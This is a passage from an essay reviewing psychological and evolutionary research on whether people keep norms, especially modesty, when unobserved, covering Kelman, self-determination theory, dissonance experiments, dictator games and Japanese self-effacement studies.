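Smith described one route from outer to inner judgement, but the social psychologist Herbert Kelman came to think that there were several outcomes, which look alike while enforcement lasts. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), he looked back on the model he had developed half a century earlier. In *compliance*, people go along with others to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In *identification*, they do so to maintain a relationship that is part of how they define themselves, such as by acting like someone they admire. In *internalization*, they accept the behaviour because it fits their own values.

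Each process makes behaviour depend on something different. If Ruth is complying, she will be modest only where her grandmother can see her or hear about it. If she identifies with her grandmother, she may be modest at school too, because she wants to be the same sort of person, but this depends on the relationship staying in her mind. A bitter quarrel, or ten years in a city where nothing reminds her of home, could end her modesty. If she has internalized the norm, she will be modest whenever the value behind it is at stake. If that value is kindness to slower readers, she might tell a librarian frankly how well she reads, since this hurts nobody.

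Kelman expected internalized behaviour to be flexible in this way and said it can lose out to a person's other values. An adult who sells herself hard at a job interview may therefore still sincerely value modesty. This makes internalization harder to detect, because someone who sincerely holds a norm may break it more often than someone who applies it mechanically.

Kelman tested the model in 1958 with Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control things the students needed, one seemed attractive, one seemed credible, and one seemed none of these. Each student filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see the answers to only one of them. He was still fresh in the students' minds when they answered the second, but not when they answered the third. Students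 who heard the powerful speaker moved towards his view only when he would see their answers. The attractive speaker's influence lasted as long as he was fresh in the students' minds, and the credible speaker's influence showed up on all three questionnaires.

This result concerns a stranger's recorded opinion, so it may not apply to someone like a grandmother, who has power, charm and credibility all at once. The experiment also suggests that identification is easy to mistake for internalization because both persist when the enforcer is only out of the room.

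### Rules swallowed whole

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory on the claim, as Deci and Ryan (2008) put it, that the type of motivation generally matters more than the amount. They contrast acting with a full sense of choice and acting under pressure. Pressure can move indoors, however. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argued that behaviour which people do not find enjoyable in itself can range from wholly controlled to truly self-regulated. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) use "internalization" for the whole process of turning outside regulation into inner regulation, and "integration" for the further step of fitting the result together with the rest of the self. The full scale has four positions, which for Ruth would look like this:

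| Position on the scale | Why Ruth keeps quiet about her reading | What to expect when nobody will scold her |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | Her grandmother would be cross | She boasts as soon as it is safe |
| Introjection | She would feel ashamed of herself | She keeps quiet, uneasily, for as long as the shame lasts |
| Identification | She thinks boasting is unkind, and this matters to her | She keeps quiet unless something matters more |
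| Integration | Not boasting fits with everything else she cares about | She keeps quiet with little inner struggle |

"Identification" here means accepting the value of a rule, whereas in Kelman's model it means attachment to a person.

*Introjection* is partial internalization, in which a person obeys a rule to avoid guilt or shame without endorsing it. Psychologists often compare it to swallowing food whole. Ruth's grandmother used to scold her, and Ruth now scolds herself. Because she does this wherever she is, her modesty could survive anonymity, emigration and promotion. Anyone who tested whether she stayed modest when unobserved would conclude that the norm was her own, even though she might be delighted to get rid of it. Sandemose's narrator, who left Jante but never got free of it, is a fictional example.

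People who regulate themselves through introjection also obey partly to feel proud of themselves, which is especially awkward for a humility norm. If Ruth keeps quiet and then congratulates herself on being less of a show-off than her classmates, she is taking pride in her own humility, the problem Evagrius complained of.

In *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, Ryan and Connell (1989) asked schoolchildren why they did things such as homework. Children who gave introjected reasons, such as feeling bad about themselves if they didn't do it, and children who said they valued the work both reported trying hard. But those who gave introjected reasons tended to be more anxious and to cope worse after failure, a difference that counting finished homework would not reveal.

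*Facilitating Internalization* (1994), by Deci and three colleagues, came closer to testing what happens when pressure stops. Students were given a dull task, watching for dots of light on a computer screen. The experimenters varied whether they explained why the task was useful, admitted that it was boring, and spoke in terms of choice rather than "should" and "must". Then they left each student alone with the computer and something else to do. Students given at least two of these supports spent more time on the task, and those who kept going tended to be the ones who said they valued it and felt free. With fewer supports, those who kept going tended to say they enjoyed the task less and felt less free. This second pattern is how introjection should look from outside, but the experiment observed it only within a single session and doesn't show how long it would last in solitude.

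Parents may produce introjection by giving or withholding affection according to how a child behaves. Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Deci (2004) found that college students who remembered their parents doing this were more likely to feel an inner compulsion to do what their parents had wanted. Their satisfaction at succeeding was short-lived, and they resented their parents more. The study relied on the students' memories, and resentful students may remember their parents as colder than they were. Still, this evidence suggests that if Ruth's grandmother goes cold for the evening whenever Ruth boasts, Ruth may stay modest but be rather unhappy about it.

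### The forbidden toy

If pressure produces obedience without endorsement, a community might do best to apply just enough pressure to stop the behaviour. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from the 1950s, gave a reason to expect this. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts, and Festinger held that people change their minds to reduce it. A child who gives up something he wants because of a severe threat has no conflict to resolve, since the threat explains why he gave it up. If the threat is mild, he needs some further reason, and may decide that he did not much want it anyway.

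*Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) describes an experiment with 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between pairs of them. The experimenter put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had to run an errand, and told the child to play with any toy but that one. Under the mild threat, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. Under the severe threat, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. He then watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes. Each child received both threats, about 45 days apart, and half received the mild one first.

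Both threats kept every child from playing with the forbidden toy, but they had different effects on how much the children liked it. After the mild threat, eight children ranked the toy lower than before, four ranked it higher and ten left it where it was. After the severe threat, none ranked it lower and 14 ranked it higher. To test whether the severe threat itself had made the toy more exciting, the experimenters ran half of the children again and took the toy out of the room without forbidding it. Seven of the 11 then ranked it higher and none lower, a result similar to that of the severe threat. Being kept from the toy apparently made it more attractive, and only the mild threat reversed this.

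Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that mild threats might help form a child's values, but their follow-up was too small to establish even that the change lasted. After 45 days, five of the 11 children who had first received the mild threat ranked the toy lower than they had at the start, compared with two of the 11 who had first received the severe threat. The difference was not statistically significant.

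Jonathan Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, tested whether boys would still follow a rule once the threat behind it was gone. He told primary-school boys that it was wrong to play with an expensive battery-powered robot, and warned some of them that he would be very angry if they touched it and would have to do something about it. He then left them with the robot and some much duller toys. Nearly all the boys in both groups obeyed. About six weeks later, a woman with no apparent connection to Freedman came to the school to give them a drawing test, and while she scored it she let them play with any of the toys, including the robot. Most of the boys who had been threatened now played with the robot, compared with only about a third of those who had just been told it was wrong.

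Of the experiments on this question, Freedman's most closely resembles the closing of an enforcing institution, because the man who made the rule had gone and another adult had given permission. By analogy, Ruth should stay modest longer if her grandmother's scolding was only just sharp enough to stop her. Mark Lepper (1973) found that the effect could spread to other conduct. Children in his study resisted a toy under either a mild or a severe threat, and some weeks later they played a game they could win by lying about their scores. Those who had received the mild threat cheated less.

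But deciding that a toy is boring is different from adopting a rule. If Ruth reduces her conflict as the preschoolers did, she may conclude that admiration isn't worth having, but it would be surprising if a seven-year-old believed that for long. Admiration is also harder to avoid than a toy robot, because she'll keep getting it whenever she reads aloud, and each time she'll have some reason to change her mind.

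### A large replication and a smaller explanation

Later findings have challenged the dissonance explanation in its most familiar experimental setting, the *induced-compliance paradigm*. In these experiments, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some are told they are free to refuse, while others are given little choice. In theory, those who feel free should experience more dissonance because they have no outside excuse for what they wrote, and so should move further towards the essay's position.

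In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who write in favour of a position they oppose change their attitude more when they feel free to refuse. They recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories. Their study was modelled on one that used 30 people in three groups. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice writers, but both groups ended up less hostile to the position they had argued for than people who wrote on a neutral subject.

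Critics replied that the test was unfair. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that even the low-choice writers felt moderately free, perhaps free enough to feel dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues answered in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that several older studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in the low-choice group, and that psychologists had counted those studies as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues say that they tested one paradigm and did not refute the theory, but they worry that it allows so many ways of reducing dissonance that almost any result could fit it. A separate commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, answers a call for broader methods with evidence from outside psychology, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing.

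None of the 39 laboratories tested the effect of forbidding a toy, so their results don't contradict Aronson and Carlsmith's rankings or Freedman's robot study, which still have the weaknesses of small studies from the 1960s. But there is now less reason to trust those studies, because much of their credibility came from a principle that looks less secure. The replication suggests that doing something may change a person's attitude whether or not he felt free to refuse. If the same is true of Ruth, practising modesty might make her think more highly of it however she came to practise it, much as Aquinas supposed when he let novices begin with their gestures.

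Freedman's result may have an explanation other than dissonance. He had told all the boys that playing with the robot was wrong. Those who also heard that a man would be angry had a vivid reason to obey, but it disappeared when the man did. The other boys had only the wrongness of playing with it to remember. The psychologist Martin Hoffman similarly argued that heavy threats turn a child's attention to what will happen to him and away from why the act is bad. On this reading, the grandmother should scold Ruth gently and also give a reason, since gentleness alone doesn't teach Ruth why the act is wrong.

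### Children who obey with nobody in the room

In a 1995 study of 103 children aged about two to three and a half, developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan had mothers ask their children to tidy up toys and to leave some especially attractive ones alone. Kochanska distinguished *committed compliance*, in which the child eagerly follows the mother's request without reminders, from *situational compliance*, in which the child cooperates but stops when the mother stops prompting. The researchers then left the children alone with the forbidden toys. Children who had shown more committed compliance tended to keep to the rule when alone, but there was no such link for situational compliance.

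Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray (2001) followed another group, of just over a hundred children, from 14 to 45 months. At every age, the children showed committed compliance more often with prohibitions than with requests to keep doing something tedious. This is weak evidence that humility norms, which are mostly prohibitions, are easier to internalize.

The child's temperament also mattered. In fearful children, gentle discipline went with a stronger conscience later. For bold children, the style of discipline made little difference, and a secure, responsive relationship with the mother mattered more. If Ruth is timid, a raised eyebrow from her grandmother might be enough to teach her modesty. If she is bold, she might ignore any amount of scolding, and if she becomes modest, it might be because she is fond of her grandmother. Kelman's work then raises the question of whether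 her modesty would outlast that fondness.

These studies are correlational, so an easy-going temperament could account for both the eager obedience and the good behaviour when alone. Also, a toddler left with some toys for a few minutes knows that her mother is coming back, so the rules can still be enforced even though she is unsupervised.

### How children learn modesty

Boasting requires an audience and some idea of what the audience thinks, so toys are a poor stand-in for it. *The Development of an Understanding of Modesty* (2000), by the University of Sussex psychologist Robin Banerjee, examined when children begin to understand what an audience thinks. British six-year-olds mostly saw little point in playing down an achievement. From about eight, children increasingly preferred a modest reply to praise and could explain this preference by how other people would react. Dawn Watling and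 Banerjee (2007) found that older primary-school children also considered who was listening, and thought modesty more fitting in front of other children than in front of adults.

So these children understood modesty as a way to manage an audience, and thought it worth adjusting to the listener. This looks like Kelman's compliance. But eight-year-olds may also find a tactical reason easier to explain than a moral one, and we can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

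Where the norm is stronger, children describe it in more moral terms. Kang Lee, Catherine Ann Cameron, Genyue Fu and colleagues (1997) read stories to Chinese and Canadian children aged seven, nine and eleven. In some stories, a child secretly does a good deed and then admits or denies it when a teacher asks who did it. Chinese children rated the denial more favourably, and the truth less favourably, than Canadian children did, and the gap widened with age. Some Chinese children objected that admitting the deed amounted to asking for the teacher's praise. Children in both countries condemned lies that covered up misdeeds, so the Chinese children were making an exception for modesty rather than being more tolerant of lying in general. Chinese schools teach this modesty explicitly by urging pupils to do good deeds without leaving their names.

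Fu, Gail Heyman, Lee and colleagues (2010) varied whether the teacher asked in front of the class or in private. Chinese children again preferred the modest lie, and older children preferred it more strongly. Rural children, and those with at least one parent outside the professions, thought worse of the immodest truth when the class could hear it. Children whose parents held more collectivist values thought more highly of the modest lie.

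A child who had fully internalized the norm might still distinguish between public and private, because telling the truth in front of the class makes the others look bad and telling a teacher quietly does not. The distinction therefore doesn't establish that the norm is about the audience. The children were also judging characters in stories. A nine-year-old who says that a modest lie is good has learned the rule, but she could be anywhere on Deci and Ryan's scale, including the point where she follows it only because her teacher would disapprove if she didn't.

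### The sense of should

The theories so far assume that a norm can eventually become independent of the people who taught it. Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett gave a reason to doubt this in *The Sense of Should* (2021). They wanted to explain why people feel obliged to do what others expect even when they foresee no reward or punishment.

Theriault, Young and Barrett start from the view that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next. When a prediction fails, the brain uses energy to process the error and learn from it. Other people are a major source of such errors, but they are easier to predict when one behaves as they expect. Someone who violates their expectations cannot be sure how they will react, and so uses more energy dealing with them. People learn to find the prospect of this unpleasant, and the researchers call the resulting pull towards others'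 expectations a sense of should. If Ruth's classmates know her as a quiet girl, she could not guess how they would take a sudden boast. She would feel that she shouldn't boast, even if she thought they might be impressed.

This feeling can be mistaken for a conscience because it requires neither a threat nor a wish to be liked, but it depends on what Ruth believes other people expect. It could last a while after she leaves them, because her predictions are habits that change slowly, but on this account it should weaken as she learns what new people expect. It also gives her little reason to be humble in private, since an opinion of her own reading that she keeps to herself doesn't make anyone else harder to predict.

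Theriault, Young and Barrett offer a theoretical synthesis and report no experiment on modesty. It is hard to measure how much energy the brain uses on a surprise, or whether conforming saves enough to matter. They also treat the sense of should as one motive among several, so Ruth could have it and also hold real values. People sometimes defy everyone around them and give up a great deal of predictability by doing so, as Smith's man of conscience does when the crowd is wrong. One could reply that such a person is still answering to expectations he learned earlier from parents or teachers, but then the account would be nearly impossible to distinguish from internalization.

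Valuing modesty is easier to tell apart from following a sense of should if the new audience wants boasting. Suppose that Ruth, grown up, joins a firm where everybody announces their successes on Monday morning and expects her to do the same. If modesty has become part of her values, she may join in because the job requires it, but she will go on disliking it and stop when she can. If she has been following a sense of should, then after a few months she will feel that staying silent on a Monday is wrong.

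## Why would evolution produce people who keep norms unobserved?

Some of the toddlers Kochanska studied already left forbidden toys alone with nobody in the room. Evolution would seem to favor opportunists instead, who keep norms in company and break them whenever it is safe and profitable. They would keep their good name and also collect the gains that scrupulous people pass up. If children inherit this temperament, opportunists should have left more descendants than anyone else, and by now nearly everyone should be one.

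Evolutionary theorists have two main explanations. The first is that natural selection favoured the capacity to internalize norms, and that people with this capacity keep some norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. The second is that people who keep norms unobserved are erring on the side of caution. They can rarely be sure that nobody will find out, and getting caught is far worse than missing an opportunity, so they act as if someone might see them. The models behind both explanations deal with cooperation, such as sharing food or helping with a joint task, and not with modesty.

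### Costly norms that travel with useful ones

The economist Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Altruism*, questioned whether opportunists know what is good for them. Animals pursue what they want, and their wants evolved to suit past conditions. Gintis argued that once human culture began to change those conditions faster than genes could adapt, people's untaught wants became a poor guide to survival. Someone who could absorb new wants from parents and neighbours would then do better. One of his examples of a useful norm is personal hygiene. Someone who washes only when observed saves some effort but presumably falls ill more often.

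This explains why people would internalize norms that benefit them. To explain norms that help others but disadvantage the follower, Gintis took up Herbert Simon's suggestion that they "hitchhike" on the useful ones. In his model, a gene that lets people internalize norms lowers their fitness (roughly, their number of surviving offspring) by a fraction u. A useful norm raises fitness by a fraction t, and an altruistic norm lowers it by a fraction s. Someone who holds both norms has a fitness of (1 − u)(1 + t)(1 − s), compared with 1 for someone without the gene. Gintis's simulations used u = 0.05 and t = 0.3. If s is 0.1, a person with both norms has a fitness of about 1.11, which is still higher than that of someone without the gene.

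A person would do better still, at about 1.24, if he dropped the altruistic norm and kept the useful one. Gintis gave two reasons why people mostly don't. First, gossip, ritual and schooling persuade many people who did not learn the altruistic norm from their parents to adopt it, and the norm survives if this pressure is strong enough to outweigh the disadvantage of following it. Second, nothing marks a norm as useful or altruistic, so neither a gene nor a child can easily separate the two kinds. In his simulation of 256 groups, the share of altruists rose from 10% to more than 85%.

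The result holds only if people aren't too ready to copy whoever is doing best. If that tendency is strong, the altruistic norm can die out, leaving only the norm that is useful to the person who holds it. Gintis thought the tendency was weak in reality, which is plausible for a village where everyone was taught the same norms, but less so for an office where boasters get promoted.

### Internalizers among opportunists

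In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated groups whose members could join a collective task and could punish those who did not. Individuals at first gave norms no weight, but natural selection could increase that weight. Internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective. Most individuals ended up with moderate internalization, though sometimes a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few were immune to norms.

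Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of the values that a norm might place on cooperating and on punishing. More than 80% of individuals cooperated under some norms that encouraged punishment. But only about 3% did under a norm that put the highest possible value on cooperating and a middling value on punishing, presumably because free riders gained too much from anyone who internalized it. In this model, selection between individuals always works against caring about norms, and only the greater success of cooperative groups can favour it. The explanation therefore depends on selection between groups having mattered in human evolution, and biologists have long disputed how much it did.

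In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) asked what keeps people cooperating when no one is looking. Each agent in their simulations knows its chance of being observed, which varies at random, and about half of all actions go unseen. Agents seen defecting lose their share of the group's benefits. While most of their group cooperates, agents that can internalize the norm grow more willing to cooperate, whether or not anyone is watching. When most of the group defects, they gradually return to calculating their own advantage.

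Internalizers started at 2% of the population and never averaged more than about a third. They made the most difference at around 10% of the population, and most of the extra cooperation came from the other agents. As more members cooperate, the group has more benefits to share, so an opportunist has more to lose and will cooperate even when the risk of detection is lower. Internalizers also helped cooperation last. In one version of the model, highly cooperative groups stayed that way 96% of the time if they contained many internalizers, compared with 76% if they contained few.

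This worked against the internalizers, whose numbers tended to fall whenever cooperation was high. They recovered when cooperation collapsed and being an internalizer was no longer a disadvantage. Opportunists therefore have an advantage in this model, but not enough to eliminate everyone else. These internalizers are also quite unlike Sandemose's fugitive from Jante, since they follow the majority around them and would soon lose a norm that their new neighbours ignored.

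### A worked example

A simple formula shows what an internalized norm can do when nobody is watching. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, review a number of models in which people weigh norms against material gain. An early one, by the economist George Akerlof, gives a person's utility, or overall satisfaction with a choice, as:

u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

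Here x is 1 if the person keeps the norm and 0 if she breaks it, and π(x) is her material payoff. The variable y is 1 if she believes in the norm and 0 if she does not, and ȳ is the share of the population who believe in it. The weights A₀, A₁ and A₂ are how much she cares about the payoff, the discomfort of acting against her belief, and the loss of reputation.

Suppose a camp expects people to share any honey they find, and 80% of its members believe in this norm. Let A₀ = 1, A₁ = 4 and A₂ = 10. A woman finds a small comb, and hoarding it would give her a payoff 3 higher than sharing it. If others would know, she would lose A₂ × 0.8 = 8 in reputation by hoarding it, so she shares it whether or not she believes in the norm.

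If the chance of detection is zero, a breach can't damage the person's reputation, so the last term of Akerlof's formula drops out. An unbeliever hoards the comb, because she gains 3 and loses nothing. A believer would gain 3 but lose 4, so she shares it. If she finds a bigger comb that is worth 6 more to hoard than to share, she hoards it and feels bad about it. With the camp watching, both women would have shared both combs, and nobody could have told which one was the believer.

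Odouard and colleagues use a different rule. Their agents compare the expected loss from being seen with what they would give up by cooperating, and they discount the second amount according to how far they have internalized the norm. If cooperating means giving up 1 and a member's share of the benefits is 2, a pure calculator cooperates when the chance of being seen is at least 50%. An agent four-fifths of the way to full internalization cooperates when the chance is at least 10%. When the chance is zero, both defect, and only an agent that has fully internalized the norm cooperates, however much it gives up. So whether a large temptation can override an internalized norm in private depends on the modeller's choice of rule, and deciding which rule is better requires evidence of how real people behave.

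### Caution as an alternative to conscience

In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) tried to explain why people help strangers they don't expect to meet again. They started from the fact that nobody can be certain a stranger won't reappear. A person who refuses to help a stranger and then keeps running into him may lose a valuable partner, which is worse than wasting one favour on someone he never sees again.

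Suppose a person meets a stranger who returns favours but stops helping anyone who refuses him. Each favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 3. If the two help each other at ten meetings, each gains 20 points. If the person always refuses, he gets the stranger's first favour, worth 3 points, and nothing afterwards, so he ends up 17 points worse off than if he had helped. If they meet only once, refusing leaves him 1 point better off. Helping therefore gains him more on average whenever the chance of meeting ten times rather than once is above one in 18, or about 6%.

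Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations, using these costs and benefits in their main examples. Each agent had an imperfect clue about whether it would meet its partner again. The first generation almost never helped partners it believed it would meet only once. When this belief had a 16% chance of being wrong, agents evolved to help such partners 87% of the time if repeated relationships averaged five meetings, and 96% if they averaged ten. When the chance of error was 7% and relationships averaged ten meetings, they helped 47% of the time.

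People can also be wrong about whether anyone is watching. Delton and colleagues expected similar reasoning to apply there, but they did not simulate this case. Steven Byrnes disputes how much a slim chance of being caught explains. The reasoning works best for pairs. Odouard and colleagues object that it assumes partners who reciprocate in kind, and that this kind of reciprocity quickly collapses in larger groups. The reasoning also requires unforgiving partners, because people lose little by a first refusal if their partners forgive it.

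Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, rejected the explanation but thought the same process could account for a human psychology of norms. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* that his work supported theirs. *Super-additive cooperation* found that neither repeated meetings nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation on its own when individuals can choose how much to help as well as whether to help, which is a problem for both explanations.

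### Certainty, envelopes and casino chips

A good way to distinguish an internalized norm from mere caution would be to observe an agent that is certain nobody can catch it. An agent that has internalized the norm should keep it until the temptation becomes too great, while one that is merely cautious and works out the odds for itself should break it for any gain at all, because it no longer risks being caught. But Delton and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have built this caution into people as a simple motive to be generous. A person with that motive might help even when certain of getting nothing back, and would be hard to distinguish from someone who had internalized a norm of generosity.

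Experimenters have come closest to making people certain that they are unobserved with the *dictator game*, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who cannot influence the decision. In the experiments Christoph Engel reviewed in 2011, dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. In the usual version, the players are anonymous to each other, but the experimenter can see who gave what.

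Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) removed that observer as well, which made the game *double-blind*. Each dictator privately opened an unmarked envelope that held ten $1 notes and some blank slips of paper, and took out a fixed number of pieces in any mix of notes and slips, so the envelope's thickness didn't show how much money was left. A few envelopes held only blank slips instead, so a recipient who got nothing could not be sure that a dictator had kept the money. About two-thirds of the dictators kept all the money, and roughly one in ten gave $4 or more. In an ordinary $10 game run by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, only about a fifth kept everything.

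Both explanations predict this drop, because caution should fade as the risk of exposure shrinks, and the reputational term in Akerlof's formula shrinks even for a believer. The more important question is why about a third still gave something. Some may have believed in sharing, and others may not have trusted the envelopes. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman (1996) found evidence for belief in a double-blind game that changed only the recipient. Dictators gave about 10% of their money to an anonymous student but about 30% to the American Red Cross. The risk of exposure was the same in both cases, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference.

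Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) tried the dictator game on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Two men working with the researchers went to bus stops in Las Vegas. One claimed to be rushing to the airport and gave people $20 in casino chips he said he had no time to cash, while the other waited nearby. In one version, the first man mentioned that the chips could be split with the other man, and in the other he did not. Nobody shared chips in either version, but some people did when they were told it was an experiment.

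This result is evidence against a general motive to be generous to any stranger nearby. It is weaker evidence against internalization, because few people grow up with a norm of splitting windfalls at bus stops, whereas an experimenter who asks someone to divide money hints that they ought to share. A defender of the cautious-error explanation could also say that visitors to Las Vegas have good reason not to expect a lasting relationship with a man at a bus stop. Together, the games suggest that much laboratory generosity depends on being observed or being asked to share, but the Red Cross result is hard to explain unless some people hold values that they act on in private.

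### From honey to boasting

Applying these models to modesty is an inference, and they fit it imperfectly. Boasting needs an audience, so in Akerlof's formula a man who is alone gains nothing from it. The honey example therefore carries over only to cases where his listeners cannot punish him.

Caution also favours modesty only where boasting is the worse mistake. A Ju/'hoan man who acts the big shot may go without shared meat, while one who is needlessly modest misses a little admiration. In a firm that promotes whoever sells himself best, staying quiet could be the worse mistake, and the same caution would teach people to boast. Gintis's distinction also depends on the setting. Modesty is a useful norm in the Kalahari camp because it keeps a man fed, but in the firm it would have to hitchhike on other norms that do benefit him.

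Neither explanation gives much reason to expect humility, because natural selection can act on a person's opinion of himself only through what he does. Partner choice could provide such a reason. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, people who depend on cooperation have reason to prefer partners who find following a shared rule rewarding in itself. A hunter who really did not place himself above the others would then have an advantage over one who only talked that way, if his companions could tell the difference.

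## Do people stay modest when nobody will judge them?

An experimenter can pay people to say what they think of themselves. Suzuki and Yamagishi (2004) did something like this with 110 Japanese students in *An experimental study of self-effacement and self-enhancement among the Japanese*. Earlier research had found that Japanese people often show *self-effacement*, rating or describing themselves below their actual standing, while North Americans tend towards its opposite, *self-enhancement*. Suzuki and Yamagishi wanted to know whether the Japanese believed their own low ratings.

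The students took a 20-question test of "cognitive ability" and then judged whether they had done better or worse than the average at their school. Some got the same reward whatever they answered, while others got a bonus if their judgement was correct. The students on the fixed reward were modest about their performance, and those offered the bonus were not. Suzuki, Yamagishi and colleagues give percentages for what is apparently the same experiment in *自己評価場面における自己提示方略の通文化性*, a comparison of Japanese and Australian students. Without the bonus, 71.8% of students said they were below average, although their answers were largely anonymous. With the bonus, 69.2% said they were above average.

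Roughly half the students should fall on each side of the average, so many in both groups were wrong, but in opposite directions. Students offered the bonus seem to have revealed a rather flattering opinion of themselves that the others kept private. The bonus did not reward boasting, since a student who correctly said "below average" earned just as much. In a later version, about 100 adults in Sapporo judged their performance without a bonus and again some months later with one. More than half put themselves below average the first time, and the tendency vanished the second time. Because the same people answered both times, the result does not depend on comparing different groups.

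### Modesty as a default

Yamagishi called this kind of modesty a *default strategy*, a safe habitual response that people use unless they have a reason not to. *A new perspective on culture-specific behavior* (Bownds, 2008) summarizes a simpler example from him and his colleagues. They offered students one of five pens as thanks for filling in a survey. Students at Hokkaido University were less likely than students at the University of Michigan to take a pen if it was the only one of its colour, because that would leave less choice for others. The difference disappeared when the researchers made it clear whether anybody could think badly of the choice, which suggests that the Japanese students were not simply showing a preference for being like everyone else.

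The reasoning resembles the evolutionary argument that people are generous because they can rarely be sure they won't meet a stranger again. A student who is unsure whether a remark will offend may lose a good deal by calling himself above average, but loses little by calling himself below it. The loss is greater in a society where someone who falls out with his friends or employer has trouble finding new ones. Because judging the risk each time is tiresome, he gets used to the safe answer and gives it even on an anonymous form. In the double-blind dictator game, anonymity was enough to make most players keep all the money. The Japanese students stayed modest when they were anonymous, but rated themselves more highly when they were paid to be right.

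On Yamagishi's account, these students were modest without an audience because they had not stopped to ask whether they had one. Anyone who saw only the unpaid answers would probably conclude instead that the students had internalized a humility norm. Modesty of this kind could last long after enforcement ended if nothing prompted people to reconsider it, then disappear quickly once something did.

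The bonus doesn't rule out internalization, though, because it also changed what the students were being asked to do. The question "Were you above average?" invites a polite answer when a stranger asks it for no stated reason, but an offer to pay for a correct answer makes it clear that the stranger wants the truth. A student who sincerely disapproves of boasting may not consider it boasting to give an honest estimate when somebody needs one. Kelman expected internalized values to be flexible in this way. The experiment does show that many students' modest ratings were a poor guide to their private estimates.

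*Modesty in self-presentation* (Yamagishi et al., 2012) extended the comparison to Americans. When participants had no stated reason for judging themselves, the Japanese again judged themselves modestly, while the Americans, especially the men, judged themselves favourably. The difference disappeared when participants earned money for a correct judgement. If Japanese modesty is partly a habit of speech, American confidence may be too.

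### A test with German students

*Default or Reactance?* (Duttle and Shichijo, 2015) reports a paid test with 100 German and 50 Japanese students. The students had one minute for each of ten puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. They then estimated how many they had solved and which fifth of their session they ranked in. Each correct estimate earned them 4 euros or the equivalent in yen, four times the reward for solving a puzzle. Before the test, about half the students answered questions that reminded them of their nationality. Among the rest, 48.1% of the Germans and 38.4% of the Japanese placed themselves too high, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Duttle and Shichijo took this as support for the default strategy.

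This support is fairly weak because only 26 Japanese students were in the group without the reminder. The unpaid questions also concerned mathematical skill and physical fitness instead of the puzzles. On those questions, the Germans rated themselves slightly above average and the Japanese slightly below, but these differences were not statistically significant either, so there was no clear difference for payment to remove. The Japanese sample also had more men, who tend to rate themselves higher. When Duttle and Shichijo adjusted for this, the Japanese students placed themselves about 0.6 of a quintile lower than the Germans did, even though both groups were paid for accuracy. The p-value was 0.08, which is weak evidence of a remaining difference and no evidence that the groups were equal.

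Japanese students who were reminded of their nationality rated themselves below average on the unpaid questions, by 7 percentile points in mathematics and 12 in fitness, but 62.5% of them placed themselves too high on the paid puzzles. The reminder shifted the Germans' answers in the opposite direction in each case. Duttle and Shichijo suggest that people follow the national habit when they answer without much thought, and resist the stereotype when money makes them think. They offered this explanation after the fact for the answers of 24 Japanese students. A follow-up survey of 114 more found the same split. Students rated their fitness below average but imagined that they would do better than average on a paid cognitive test. But a student can be good at cognitive tests and still be unfit, so comparing the two ratings doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

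### The case for sincere self-criticism

The Canadian psychologist Steven Heine has argued for many years that Japanese self-criticism is mostly genuine. In 2000, he, Toshitake Takata and Darrin Lehman tried to measure it without asking people to describe themselves. Japanese and Canadian students took a bogus test and were shown gradually more evidence of how they compared with an average student at their university, stopping whenever they felt they had seen enough. The Japanese students were slow to conclude that they had done better than average, and the Canadians were slow to conclude that they had done worse. The study measured how much evidence students wanted, which few of them would think to adjust for the sake of appearances.

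Heine and colleagues reported a related result in 2001. After being told how they had done on one task, Japanese students worked longer on a similar one if they had failed the first, whereas North Americans worked longer if they had succeeded. The Japanese students had no obvious audience to impress with their modesty, and they seem to have treated the failure as information about what to improve. This fits a self-critical attitude, though it does not show that they thought they were worse than other people.

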